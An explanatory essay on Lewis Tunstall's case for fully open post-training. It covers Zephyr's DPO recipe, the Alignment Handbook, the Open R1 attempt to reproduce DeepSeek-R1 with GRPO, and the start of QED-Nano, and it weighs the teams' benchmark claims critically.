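# Lewis Tunstall's case for open, reproducible alignment and post-training

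## Who Lewis Tunstall is and what he means by open

Lewis Tunstall is a research scientist at Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets. Since 2023 he has worked on post-training, which is all the training a language model goes through after it has learned to predict text. It is meant to make the model follow instructions, suit its users' preferences or reason through problems. He thinks developers should publish the whole recipe along with the finished model, including the data, the code, the settings and the order of the steps. His team has tried to do this, first with a chat model called Zephyr and later with the reasoning projects Open R1 and QED-Nano.

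Tunstall usually uses "alignment" to mean making a model's answers match what people prefer. AI safety researchers often use the word more broadly, to include whether a very capable system would pursue goals its makers never intended.

He came to the field from theoretical physics. After a doctorate at the University of Adelaide, he moved to Bern to do research in particle physics. He told the podcast Learning from Machine Learning in October 2023 that a friend there had shown him about a hundred lines of code that picked out signals in collision data better than physicists had managed in some twenty years of work. He left for a start-up, and he and his colleague Leandro von Werra began writing a book to learn about transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, became the third author of *Natural Language Processing with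 Transformers*, and the collaboration led Tunstall and von Werra to jobs at the company. Tunstall has since contributed to TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), a free software library for post-training that von Werra started. By 2026 he led Hugging Face's post-training team, whose task, according to his biography at CERN, is to develop "fully open models, datasets, and training recipes".

Tunstall has no known essay or manifesto that argues the case at length. His own words come from podcast interviews in 2023, remarks to journalists in 2025, the slides of a talk from May 2025 and the abstract of a lecture from August 2026. His short posts on Hugging Face discuss methods, such as a way of teaching Llama models to reason about medicine, not the general argument. Teams wrote the papers and project reports that carry his name, so these are good evidence of what his group did and agreed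 to publish, but weaker evidence of what he thinks.

### The stages of post-training

A newly trained language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. The first remedy is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect instructions with example answers and adjust the model's parameters to make each successive word of those answers more probable. To repeat this step, an outsider needs the exact starting model, the examples, the format that separates instruction from answer, and the training script with its settings, such as the size of each adjustment and the number of passes through the data.

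Tunstall was working on an open counterpart to ChatGPT when he recorded SuperDataScience's podcast *NLP with Transformers, feat. Hugging Face’s Lewis Tunstall* (2023). He explained that paying people to write training examples costs a lot, so most developers generated them with ChatGPT or GPT-4. He added that OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to train competitors. Relying on these models also makes the work harder to reproduce. If OpenAI changes or retires the model that wrote the examples, nobody can generate the same ones again, and the step can be repeated only with the saved dataset.

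The next stage, preference tuning, uses two or more answers to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to these judgements. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Tunstall illustrated this on SuperDataScience with OpenAI's early work on summaries, where human judges could say which summary they would rather read, whereas automatic measures counted overlapping words. Training also keeps the model close to its earlier state, because a model trained only to raise its score can end up producing useless answers.

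An outsider who wants to repeat preference tuning therefore needs the prompts, the competing answers, the judgements and the instructions the judges followed. For RLHF, they also need the reward model and the reinforcement learning settings. Tunstall told Learning from Machine Learning that the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization, was so sensitive to these settings that his team was running thousands of experiments to find values that worked. He thought this sensitivity, along with the cost of preference data and computing time, explained why users had shared so many instruction-tuned models on Hugging Face and so few trained with RLHF.

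A further stage trains models to reason. The model attempts problems, typically in mathematics or coding, whose answers can be checked by a program called a verifier, so no human has to rate each attempt. The training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. To reproduce this stage, an outsider needs the problems, the reference answers and the verifier. Small details of the verifier can matter, because one that rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2 penalizes correct answers. The outsider also needs to know how many attempts the model made at each problem, how long each attempt could be, and how the rewards changed the model's parameters.

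Each stage starts from the model the last one produced, so if an early dataset is missing, the later stages can't be reproduced properly either. Even a complete recipe will rarely yield identical parameters, because training involves random choices and hardware differs. A researcher can reasonably hope for a model with about the same abilities, and enough control over the steps to find out which of them produced those abilities.

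### Three degrees of openness

In May 2025, Tunstall gave a talk called *DeepSeek-R1 and the Rise of Open Large Reasoning Models*. R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. One slide shows a spectrum of openness with three positions. At the closed end, a company offers its model only through an API, where users send text to the company's servers and get text back. In the middle, the company lets anyone download the model's weights, or parameters. At the fully open end, the company also releases the training data and training code.

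Tunstall reserves the term "open source" for this last position, but many others use it more loosely. In *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner*, Meyer (2025) wrote that DeepSeek had open-sourced much of its work, while noting that the company had outlined its method without releasing the full recipe or the datasets. Tunstall was using his stricter definition before R1 came out. In a November 2023 interview, Humans of AI's *Inside Hugging Face with Lewis Tunstall*, he defined open source as publishing all the code and data that go into a system, reasoning that new technology is typically better made in the open.

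Tunstall sees value in the middle position. According to his slide, people can fine-tune and align open weights, and can run them on their own machines or with a provider of their choice. He also lists three faults: data contamination, "no control for content creators", and reproducibility. He gives each only a few words, so the reasoning behind them has to be reconstructed, partly from his earlier interviews.

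Contamination means that a model's training data include questions from a test, so the model may score well because it has already seen the answers. Tunstall described the problem to Learning from Machine Learning in 2023. The standard tests never change and are copied all over the internet, so anyone who trains on scraped web pages has to work hard to filter them out. A sceptic can search the training data for test questions if the data are public. With only the weights, the sceptic can look for signs of memorisation, but that is indirect evidence.

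This is probably the most practical of the three complaints, though open data are not the only remedy. Tunstall helped build a benchmark called RAFT, which gave entrants a handful of labelled examples and kept the test answers hidden. A fresh or secret test like this can measure a closed model fairly well. Open data instead let outsiders recheck old scores, including those on tests that leaked long ago. But a developer can still publish a contaminated dataset, so someone has to check it.

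The complaint about content creators is harder to interpret. It probably means that writers, artists and programmers cannot object to the use of their work, or ask for payment, if they cannot find out whether a developer used it. DeepSeek, for example, has described the data for R1's underlying model as plain web pages and e-books, so authors cannot tell from that description whether their own work was included. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquired its data.

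But publishing the data gives creators information, not control. An author who finds their novel in a public dataset still needs a law or policy that compels someone to remove it, and the model already trained on it will remain in circulation. Publication may even make things worse for the author, since everyone who downloads the dataset gets a copy of the novel. Full openness can therefore conflict with creators' interests, and the slide doesn't resolve that conflict.

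Tunstall's own projects most directly address the lack of reproducibility. Someone with R1's weights can run the model but can't reproduce its training, and so can't test which parts of the method were responsible for its performance. Tunstall noted that DeepSeek's technical report left out the training code, the trade-offs at different scales, the verifiers and the data. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Tunstall was a referee for the R1 study, which *Nature* published in September 2025, and DeepSeek responded to the reviews by describing the kinds of data it had used. It still did not publish the data. A commentary on the study, introduced in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, also criticized the opaque training data and the difficulty of reproducing the work.

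Tunstall has since suggested that published research leaves out more than data and code. In the abstract of his August 2026 lecture, CERN's *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* (2026), he describes training reports as written with "rosy retrospection", omitting sudden failures, subtle bugs that ruin a run for days, and most of the decisions that mattered. If he is right, even a release that is fully open by the standard of his 2025 slide can give outsiders a working procedure but little idea of why its authors chose it, so a good recipe would also need records of what failed.

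### What openness is supposed to achieve

On the positive side, Tunstall credits open data and code with fostering innovation, building trust and letting anybody build on the result.

The argument about trust seems to be that outsiders can check a developer's statements instead of taking them on faith. The dispute over R1's origins supports this argument but also shows its limits. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from them. Because DeepSeek kept its data private, nobody could settle the matter by inspection. Tunstall told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts at replication suggested the method worked well enough without such copying. Replication therefore gave some grounds for trust without access to the data, though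 it showed only that DeepSeek's account was plausible.

"Anybody" also needs some qualification, because a recipe is of little use to people who cannot afford to run it. Tunstall acknowledged this in 2023, telling Learning from Machine Learning that fine-tuning had once cost ten to thirty dollars but could cost hundreds or thousands with larger models. He argued that open research also lowers the cost. One example was LoRA, a technique that leaves most of a model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, perhaps a million instead of the seven billion that full fine-tuning would adjust.

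Tunstall has explained innovation more fully than any other benefit of openness. On SuperDataScience, he said his biggest personal reason for valuing access to models was that a large community can discover things that would be much harder to find through an API from a few companies. A former physicist, he compared the alternative to the Cold War, when scientists stopped sharing information, which he believed harmed humanity.

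His favourite example came from Llama, the family of models whose weights Meta had released. The first Llama could handle only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, too few for summarising long documents. Tunstall told Learning from Machine Learning that "literally random people on Reddit" then found small changes to the model's embeddings, the numbers that represent its input, that raised the limit to 8,000 and then 16,000 tokens. He said this insight contributed to Llama 2, but he did not say how Meta had used it, so we have only his word that it did. He called the process a feedback loop, in which a company releases a model, strangers improve it, and the company's next model benefits.

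The example supports the case for open weights much better than the case for full openness. The Reddit users needed access to the model's internals, which no API would have allowed, but they did not need Meta's training data. The same is true of QLoRA, a 2023 method, demonstrated on Llama, that stores a model's parameters at lower precision so that people can fine-tune very large models on modest hardware. R1 is in the middle of the spectrum, and it too led to a great deal of work. Tunstall counted about 2,500 derivatives of DeepSeek's eight models, with 4.4 million downloads in the previous thirty days.

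Another case he mentioned on SuperDataScience better supports publishing data. Graduate students at Stanford used an OpenAI model to generate a set of instructions and answers called Alpaca, for roughly $300 and, he guessed, a few days' work. He said that dataset launched the wave of instruction-following Llama models. Other people could reuse the data directly, which they could not have done if the students had released only their model's weights. However, Alpaca is also an example of open work that depended on a closed model.

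Tunstall also argued that a private company would have kept something like QLoRA to itself as a competitive advantage. That is plausible for some techniques, but his own tools build on research that private companies published. Google researchers published the transformer, and TRL began when von Werra rewrote the code behind an OpenAI paper on learning from human preferences. Closed companies have shared very important ideas, but they have more often withheld the material needed to repeat their results.

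Hugging Face has a commercial interest in openness. It hosts open models and datasets, and sells enterprise plans, storage and computing services for running models. Every popular release gives people another reason to use the site. By September 2025, R1 had become its most popular open-weight model, with 10.9 million downloads. Tunstall has acknowledged the paid services, and in 2023 he described the company as mainly a platform on which others build. This commercial interest is a reason to check his claims about the benefits of openness against results. It explains his enthusiasm for open weights better than his demand for complete recipes, since R1 drew users to the site while its training data was still unpublished.

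## 2023 and 2024: publishing a recipe for preference tuning

In an interview that Learning from Machine Learning released on 3 October 2023, Tunstall described a shortage of RLHF models that his team was trying to remedy. The team was acquiring preference data and searching for settings that would make proximal policy optimization (PPO) work reliably on Llama and Falcon, two popular families of open models. He hoped to give the community the code, datasets and models.

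Tunstall also told Learning from Machine Learning that the team was exploring two alternatives. One was rejection sampling, in which a model generates several answers and is then trained on the best. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues had published that May. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert recalls that it took until about the autumn for anyone to find the data and settings that made DPO work. Lambert helped find them as a co-author of Zephyr-7B, the chat model that Tunstall's team released later in October. Zephyr became the team's best-known recipe, and it used DPO even though the team had set out to make PPO stable.

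### Zephyr's three training steps

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs or judgements of a stronger one. The team started from Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model whose weights Mistral AI had released.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a public collection of 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5 Turbo generated. Training on the whole collection produced a chatbot that made capitalization mistakes and opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization, which was wrong in about 5% of the data, and filtered out the unhelpful replies. That left about 200,000 dialogues, and the team trained the final model on them for one epoch.

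The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four different language models. GPT-4, rather than human raters, had scored every answer for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and following instructions. For each prompt, the team took the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always choosing the worst answer would have made the pairs less varied and too easy to tell apart.

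The last step trained the model on these pairs with DPO, in three passes. Tunstall and Beeching's workshop slides, *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, illustrate the purpose of this step with the question of whether pineapple on pizza is a crime. After supervised fine-tuning, a model may answer that it is a crime under the Geneva Convention. A pair that marks "No" as better than "Yes" pushes the model towards the right answer.

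### How DPO works

In RLHF, training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, scaled by a number called β, for moving away from the starting model, known as the reference. Tunstall and Beeching point out in their slides that developers therefore have to work with three language models at once: the one in training, the reference and the reward model.

DPO removes the reward model with some algebra. The best possible solution to the RLHF problem has a known form, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the language model itself:

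r(x, y) = β log( p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y an answer, p is the probability that the optimal model gives the answer, and p₀ is the probability under the reference. Z(x) depends only on the prompt. (The formula in the Zephyr paper lacks the first logarithm, a slip that does not carry over to the training objective.)

The second ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into choices. It assumes that a judge prefers one answer to another with probability σ(m), where m is the difference between their rewards and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels in the subtraction. Putting the model in training in place of the optimal one gives the loss for each pair:

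loss = −log σ( β × (a − b) )

In this formula, a is log(p/p₀) for the preferred answer and b is the same quantity for the rejected one. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

The Zephyr paper uses β = 0.1. At the start of training the model is identical to the reference, so a and b are both 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training moves a to +2 and b to −3, the preferred answer becomes about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of preferring the right answer, and the loss falls to 0.47. With β = 0.01 the same shift would reduce the loss only to 0.67, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference.

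The loss depends only on the difference between a and b. If a were −1 and b were −6, the loss would still be 0.47, even though the preferred answer would have become less likely.

PPO generates and scores new answers throughout training, whereas DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. That makes β easier to tune, according to RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but it also makes the model dependent on what the dataset covers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later studies in which carefully tuned PPO matched or beat DPO on difficult tasks. DPO's main contribution was making preference tuning feasible for many more people.

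### Zephyr's scores

Zephyr's training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips. The model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks answers to two-part questions out of ten. Meta's Llama2-Chat-70B, which is ten times as large and was trained with RLHF on a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-4 scored 8.99. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so these scores are now useful mostly as evidence about the recipe.

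The comparison with Llama makes that recipe look more effective than it was. Mistral's own chat version of the same starting model scored 6.84, so a good part of Zephyr's strength probably came from Mistral 7B. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, Llama scored 92.7% and Zephyr 90.6%. Zephyr was also much weaker than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding.

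In a better test of the recipe, Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways, making one pass through the data at each stage.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback pairs | 7.00 | 86.1% |

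Without supervised fine-tuning, the model learned the chat format poorly and kept printing the markers that separate speakers' turns after it had answered. Imitating UltraFeedback's best answers (third row) made the model worse, while DPO, which also used the rejected answers, improved its MT-Bench score. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the contrast between better and worse answers.

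The evidence for DPO is weaker than Tunstall and colleagues suggest, however. They reported a large increase on both tests, but the AlpacaEval gain was 0.4 percentage points, and each score had an uncertainty of about 1.2. Only the final model, which had three passes of DPO, showed a clear improvement on that test.

Those extra passes caused overfitting but did no visible harm to the chat scores. After a single pass the model ranked nearly all its training pairs correctly, usually a sign that it has memorized them and will do worse on anything new. Yet the best model came from one pass of supervised fine-tuning and three of DPO. Going from one pass of DPO to three raised the MT-Bench score by 0.34, almost exactly as much as adding DPO had in the four-way experiment. In Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, Lambert cautioned that people often regard MT-Bench differences of this size as noise, so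 either gain may be noise.

### The Alignment Handbook and its users

On 10 November 2023 the team released the training code for Zephyr in the Alignment Handbook, a public code repository. According to its introduction, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, people had few public resources on how to train models on preferences, "what data to collect, and what metrics to measure". Each recipe is a file with all the settings for one training run, and a small set of scripts carries out the steps. The installation instructions specify an exact version of PyTorch, the underlying software library, for reproducibility.

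The same day, the team released No Robots, a dataset of 10,000 instructions with example answers, all written by skilled human writers. Developers could use it for supervised fine-tuning without relying on OpenAI's models, although it was a twentieth the size of Zephyr's filtered UltraChat. It had no preference pairs, so it could not replace GPT-4's judgements.

In January 2024 the Handbook added a comparison of DPO with two newer methods. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between two answers widens, which encourages overfitting. Identity preference optimization (IPO) aims for a fixed gap instead, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) does not need pairs, only single answers labeled good or bad. It borrows from prospect theory, which holds that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

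The team ran all three methods on two models, each with its own dataset, at ten values of β from 0.01 to 0.9, for a total of 60 runs. According to *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, the Handbook's guide to the experiment, a β of 0.01 could be effective in some configurations. Anyone comparing the methods at a single value of β might therefore have picked the wrong winner. The team published the datasets and a selection of the trained models, and offered the rest on request.

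More recipes followed in 2024, including ones for a coding assistant, a much larger Zephyr with 141 billion parameters, and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes its own answers against written principles. By May 2025 the repository had 30 contributors, and users had made 442 copies to work on. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported in *RLHF and RLAIF in GPT-NeoX* that it had used the Zephyr settings to add preference tuning to its own training library.

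The most useful reuse of the recipe also corrected its data. Argilla, a company that makes tools for inspecting data, found answers in UltraFeedback that GPT-4 had criticized harshly but given the highest score, 10. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples and told the Zephyr team. It then built new pairs using the average of GPT-4's ratings for each quality instead of the overall score that came with each critique. This changed the preferred answer in about half the cases.

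Argilla trained a model called Notus on the new pairs and released it on 1 December 2023, three weeks after the Zephyr code. Argilla kept the rest of the recipe the same, so any difference between the two models should come from the preference data or chance. Argilla reported that Notus did better than Zephyr on AlpacaEval and about equally well on MT-Bench. Since changing half the labels left the MT-Bench score about the same, either the recipe seems to work despite many bad labels or MT-Bench is too coarse to show their effect.

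The episode is good evidence for publishing data as well as weights. The Zephyr paper describes choosing answers by their mean score, whereas Argilla's account implies that the released pairs relied on the overall score. A reader with only the paper and the weights could not have discovered this discrepancy. The team later found a bug in TRL that had cut supervised training short. After allowing for both problems, the team got comparable results with one pass of DPO at β = 0.01 instead of three at β = 0.1.

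Argilla's averages still involve an unstated choice of values. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that reducing several ratings to a single verdict requires a decision whenever helpfulness and safety conflict.

Other users had less success. In *Question*, on Hugging Face, eengad reported testing a version of the recipe on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Its MT-Bench score rose from 4.22 to 4.35 after DPO, about a third of the gain in Zephyr's four-way experiment. eengad also had to ask which β the run had used, because the Handbook's default had changed. In a forum post, *Fine-tune a SFT model with direct preference optimization (DPO) Notebook*, someone else asked whether anyone had managed to run the code from Tunstall and Beeching's workshop, since the software apparently rejected β as a setting. Published recipes stop working if they aren't updated as the libraries they depend on change.

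### Dependence on closed models

The main objection to calling Zephyr an open recipe is that it relied heavily on OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the dialogues, GPT-4 scored the answers that became preference pairs, and GPT-4 then evaluated the finished model on both chat tests. Tunstall and colleagues named the use of GPT-4 as an evaluator as the study's main limitation, because it is biased towards models distilled from it and towards long answers, even incorrect ones. Since Zephyr was also trained on preferences drawn from GPT-4's scores, its test results can't show whether its answers were better or just closer to the kind GPT-4 rates highly.

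Before Zephyr came out, Tunstall told Learning from Machine Learning that evaluating chatbots and collecting human preferences were both bottlenecks for the field, and that researchers were trying GPT-4 in place of people for both tasks. The older multiple-choice tests were a poor alternative. He described a model that did extremely well on them after training on an academic dataset but was "atrocious" to chat with.

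The multiple-choice tests avoid the biased judge, and Zephyr beat the other seven-billion-parameter models in the paper on all four. But prompts from one of the tests, TruthfulQA, had leaked into the training data. Argilla removed them in a later version of UltraFeedback, which is listed in Hugging Face's *Preference Datasets for DPO*. Zephyr's score of 57.4 on TruthfulQA, against 44.9 for Llama2-Chat-70B, is therefore unreliable. Open data allowed the kind of contamination check that Tunstall had argued for, and the check cast doubt on his own team's result.

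Other open chat models also depended on OpenAI's models. Lambert (2024), in *Life after DPO*, traces open chat models back to Alpaca, trained on an OpenAI model's outputs, and Vicuna, trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. This dependence continued after Zephyr. Seventeen months after ChatGPT's release, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* that nobody had produced a fully open replication of ChatGPT's fine-tuning. Tülu 3, a thorough open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in late 2024, still used GPT-4o to write and judge answers.

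Delta learning, a method from 2025, has gone furthest towards removing the need for a closed model as judge. Developers take the preferred answers from a weak open model and the rejected ones from an even weaker one, so they need no strong model to rank them. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes a model that began with 76.0% on a test of school mathematics. Imitating the weak answers cut its score to 46.4%, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.5%. The pattern resembles Zephyr's four-way experiment, where imitation also hurt and contrast helped. Because a program can check answers to mathematics problems, this score did not depend on GPT-4's judgments either. Open-ended conversation has no answer key, so measuring it still requires human judges or a strong model.

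## 2025 and 2026: rebuilding undisclosed reasoning training

In 2025 Tunstall's work turned to reasoning models, whose answers a program can often check. In January DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and seven related models, along with a technical report, but not the training data or code. On 28 January Hugging Face announced Open R1, a project to recreate the missing data and code.

The launch post, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* (2025), set out three steps:

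1. Have R1 write solutions to many problems and train smaller models on them, as DeepSeek had done for its six distilled models.
2. Rebuild the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek had trained without any example solutions.
3. Take a raw language model through the whole sequence, from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to reinforcement learning.

The team had titled the post "a fully open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1", and one reader objected that without evaluation numbers "you can't call it reproduction". The author replied that the post introduced the project and did not claim that the team had reproduced R1 yet. Another reader argued that without DeepSeek's dataset and settings, nobody could tell whether a difference in scores came from the data or from the replication method. The author answered that DeepSeek had never released the code or data behind its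 language models, so the team would have to make its best guesses.

People use "reproduce" to mean several things. One is rerunning an evaluation to see whether a finished model gets its reported score. Another is repeating a training run to see whether the same starting model and data produce a similar model. A third is building something new from parts of a release, which may work well even if some of the original claims were wrong. DeepSeek's weights allowed the Open R1 team to rerun evaluations and build on the models, but to repeat the training, the team first had to create substitutes for the missing data and code.

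### How GRPO works

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the company used one reward for accuracy and another for format. For code, it checked accuracy with test cases from competitions.

PPO, the older algorithm, normally trains a second model to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO uses a simpler yardstick, which Schmid, in *Mini-R1*, explains in a tutorial. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. Each answer then gets an advantage:

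advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training makes the words of the correct answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when it is rarer, so one correct answer among sixteen would get about +3.9.

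If all four answers are wrong or all four are right, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time. This makes the choice of data, one of the things DeepSeek withheld, especially important.

### Rerunning DeepSeek's tests

The team first retested the six distilled models. The project's code repository, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), compares the results with DeepSeek's on four benchmarks: AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH-500 (500 more), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). On the last three, all 18 scores were within 2.4 points of DeepSeek's reported scores.

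The gaps on AIME 2024 were wider. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 63.0, compared with the 70.0 DeepSeek had reported, and the seven-billion-parameter (7B) Qwen model scored 50.8, compared with 55.5. Two of the smaller models scored slightly higher than DeepSeek had reported.

Hugging Face thought the number of answers sampled per problem probably explained the differences. DeepSeek had reported averages over 4 to 64 answers per problem without saying which number it used for which benchmark. With four answers to each of 30 problems, chance could easily shift a score near 65% by four points, but with 64 answers the shift would typically be about one point. The seven-point gap could therefore be luck if DeepSeek sampled four answers, but that is very unlikely if it sampled 64.

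The team had the same problem with its own scores. Hugging Face's second *Open R1* update (2025) reported a score of 43.3 on AIME 2024 for DeepSeek's 7B model, and a reader asked why DeepSeek had reported 55.5. Every AIME score in that update equals a whole number of problems out of 30, so the team had probably counted one answer per problem. When the team later averaged 64 answers per problem, the same model scored 50.8 in one table and 51.3 in another.

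On the whole, the reruns support DeepSeek's claims about how well its distilled models perform. They required only the weights and a testing program, so they support the case for open weights more than the case for complete recipes.

### Training on R1's outputs

DeepSeek trained its distilled models on 600,000 of R1's reasoning traces, the written-out working that precedes an answer. It did not release the traces, so the Open R1 team generated its own. Working with Numina, a group that collects mathematics problems, the team used 512 Nvidia H100 chips to have R1 write two solutions to each of 400,000 problems. A checking program found at least one correct answer for 55% of the problems. A Llama model then rechecked some of the rejected problems and recovered 28,000, mostly ones whose answers the program had trouble reading.

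The result was OpenR1-Math-220k, which the team published in February 2025 together with the unfiltered data. The team also reported that when R1 had solved a problem correctly more than once, using a reward model to choose the best solution gave no better results than choosing at random. One reader checked some of the labels with the same program and could not reproduce them. This check would have been impossible with DeepSeek's traces, which were unpublished.

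The team announced that a model trained on this dataset matched DeepSeek's 7B model, but that claim was generous. The two tied on AIME 2025, and the new model was one point behind on MATH-500, but it solved two fewer of the 30 problems on AIME 2024.

The team made a better attempt on 26 May. It released 350,000 traces covering mathematics, code and science, used them to train OpenR1-Distill-7B from a version of the model DeepSeek had started with, and declared step 1 complete.

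| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | 52.7 | 89.0 | 52.8 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek's 7B model | 51.3 | 93.5 | 52.4 | 37.4 |

The open model did as well or slightly better on three tests but was 4.5 points behind on MATH-500. According to the model's information page, Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, the team tracked scores on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and an earlier version of LiveCodeBench during training, but not on MATH-500. If those scores influenced the team's choices, the recipe may have become tuned to the three tests, which could explain the gap. The page doesn't establish that this happened, but MATH-500 is probably the fairest of the four tests because the team wasn't tracking it.

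The same page lists the training settings, random seed and software versions, and links to the logs. The dataset is also public, so anyone with eight suitable chips can try to repeat the run. Because R1 wrote all the traces, the experiment confirms that a small model can learn from R1's reasoning but doesn't show how R1 learned to reason, which was the purpose of steps 2 and 3.

### The unfinished steps

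On 4 February 2025, Tunstall told Meyer that the project would have "in a few weeks a first end-to-end demonstration" of the method, from the datasets to the final models. The team took nearly sixteen more weeks to complete step 1 alone, and Tunstall marked step 3 as work in progress in his slides that May. The team never announced finishing step 2 or step 3 in the project's news log, which ends on 26 May 2025, so by that record Open R1 did not deliver the demonstration.

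The team made a serious attempt at step 2, aiming to match a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone. Tunstall kept a public logbook of the attempt under his username, lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*.

On 1 April he reported a serious bug in the accuracy reward. The program could not parse plain reference answers such as "6", and whenever parsing failed, it gave the model full marks regardless of its response. After the fix, training with the default settings was unstable, and answers grew uncontrollably long midway through. Runs were more stable without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which he had expected to prevent these problems. The model learned the required format only after he relaxed the rules about tags and line breaks. In one run it began a sensible analysis of a puzzle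 about dwarves and teacups, then produced long strings of hyphenated nonsense.

By 11 April the runs were steadier, but the rewards in training kept rising while scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 rose and then fell. Tunstall suspected that the training problems were too easy or too unlike the tests. Removing the easier ones helped, and so did switching to a dataset of competition problems from DAPO, another group's improved version of GRPO. By the logbook's last entry the curves looked promising, but there was no finished model.

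This is a better record of how training goes than most published reports, which, Tunstall later complained, leave out the failures. Other developers could use it to avoid the same reward bug or start with more stable settings. But the replication of R1-Zero was incomplete.

Other groups got further. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication work, lists DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero among the projects that trained models with verifiable rewards. DAPO's model scored 50 on AIME 2024, against 47 for the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone. The claim in Tunstall's logbook that DAPO also beat DeepSeek's distilled model of that size is wrong, since DeepSeek had reported 72.6 for that model. In September, Tunstall told Scientific American that the evidence was "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning could produce very high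 performance. The community largely verified DeepSeek's central claim, but the decisive runs came from outside Open R1.

Hugging Face also questioned DeepSeek's account of an "aha moment" in which its model learned during training to stop and reconsider its work. Hugging Face's second update cited researchers at Sea AI Lab who found that simple prompts could get base models to do much the same without that training. The behaviour may therefore owe more to the base model than to reinforcement learning. Hugging Face added that nobody had yet obtained gains on other base models, such as Llama 3, comparable to those on Qwen. Six days earlier, Tunstall had told Meyer that the method worked on "a whole range of different models" and could teach Llama mathematics almost from scratch.

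### QED-Nano

In April 2026 Tunstall and seven co-authors from four institutions released QED-Nano, a four-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for olympiad problems in ordinary language. AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) object in *QED-Nano* that the training pipelines behind them "remain largely undisclosed". The team makes this objection jointly, but it closely matches what Tunstall has said himself. He led the work on large-scale reinforcement learning infrastructure and ran the largest training and evaluation experiments.

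The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team collected about 5,000 problems and had DeepSeek-Math-V2, a model with 685 billion parameters, write 7,500 proofs for 4,300 of them. The team also kept the incorrect proofs, since the small model might still learn from them how to write a proof. The small model learned to write better proofs, but it also began producing answers hundreds of thousands of tokens long, often repeating itself until it reached the length limit.

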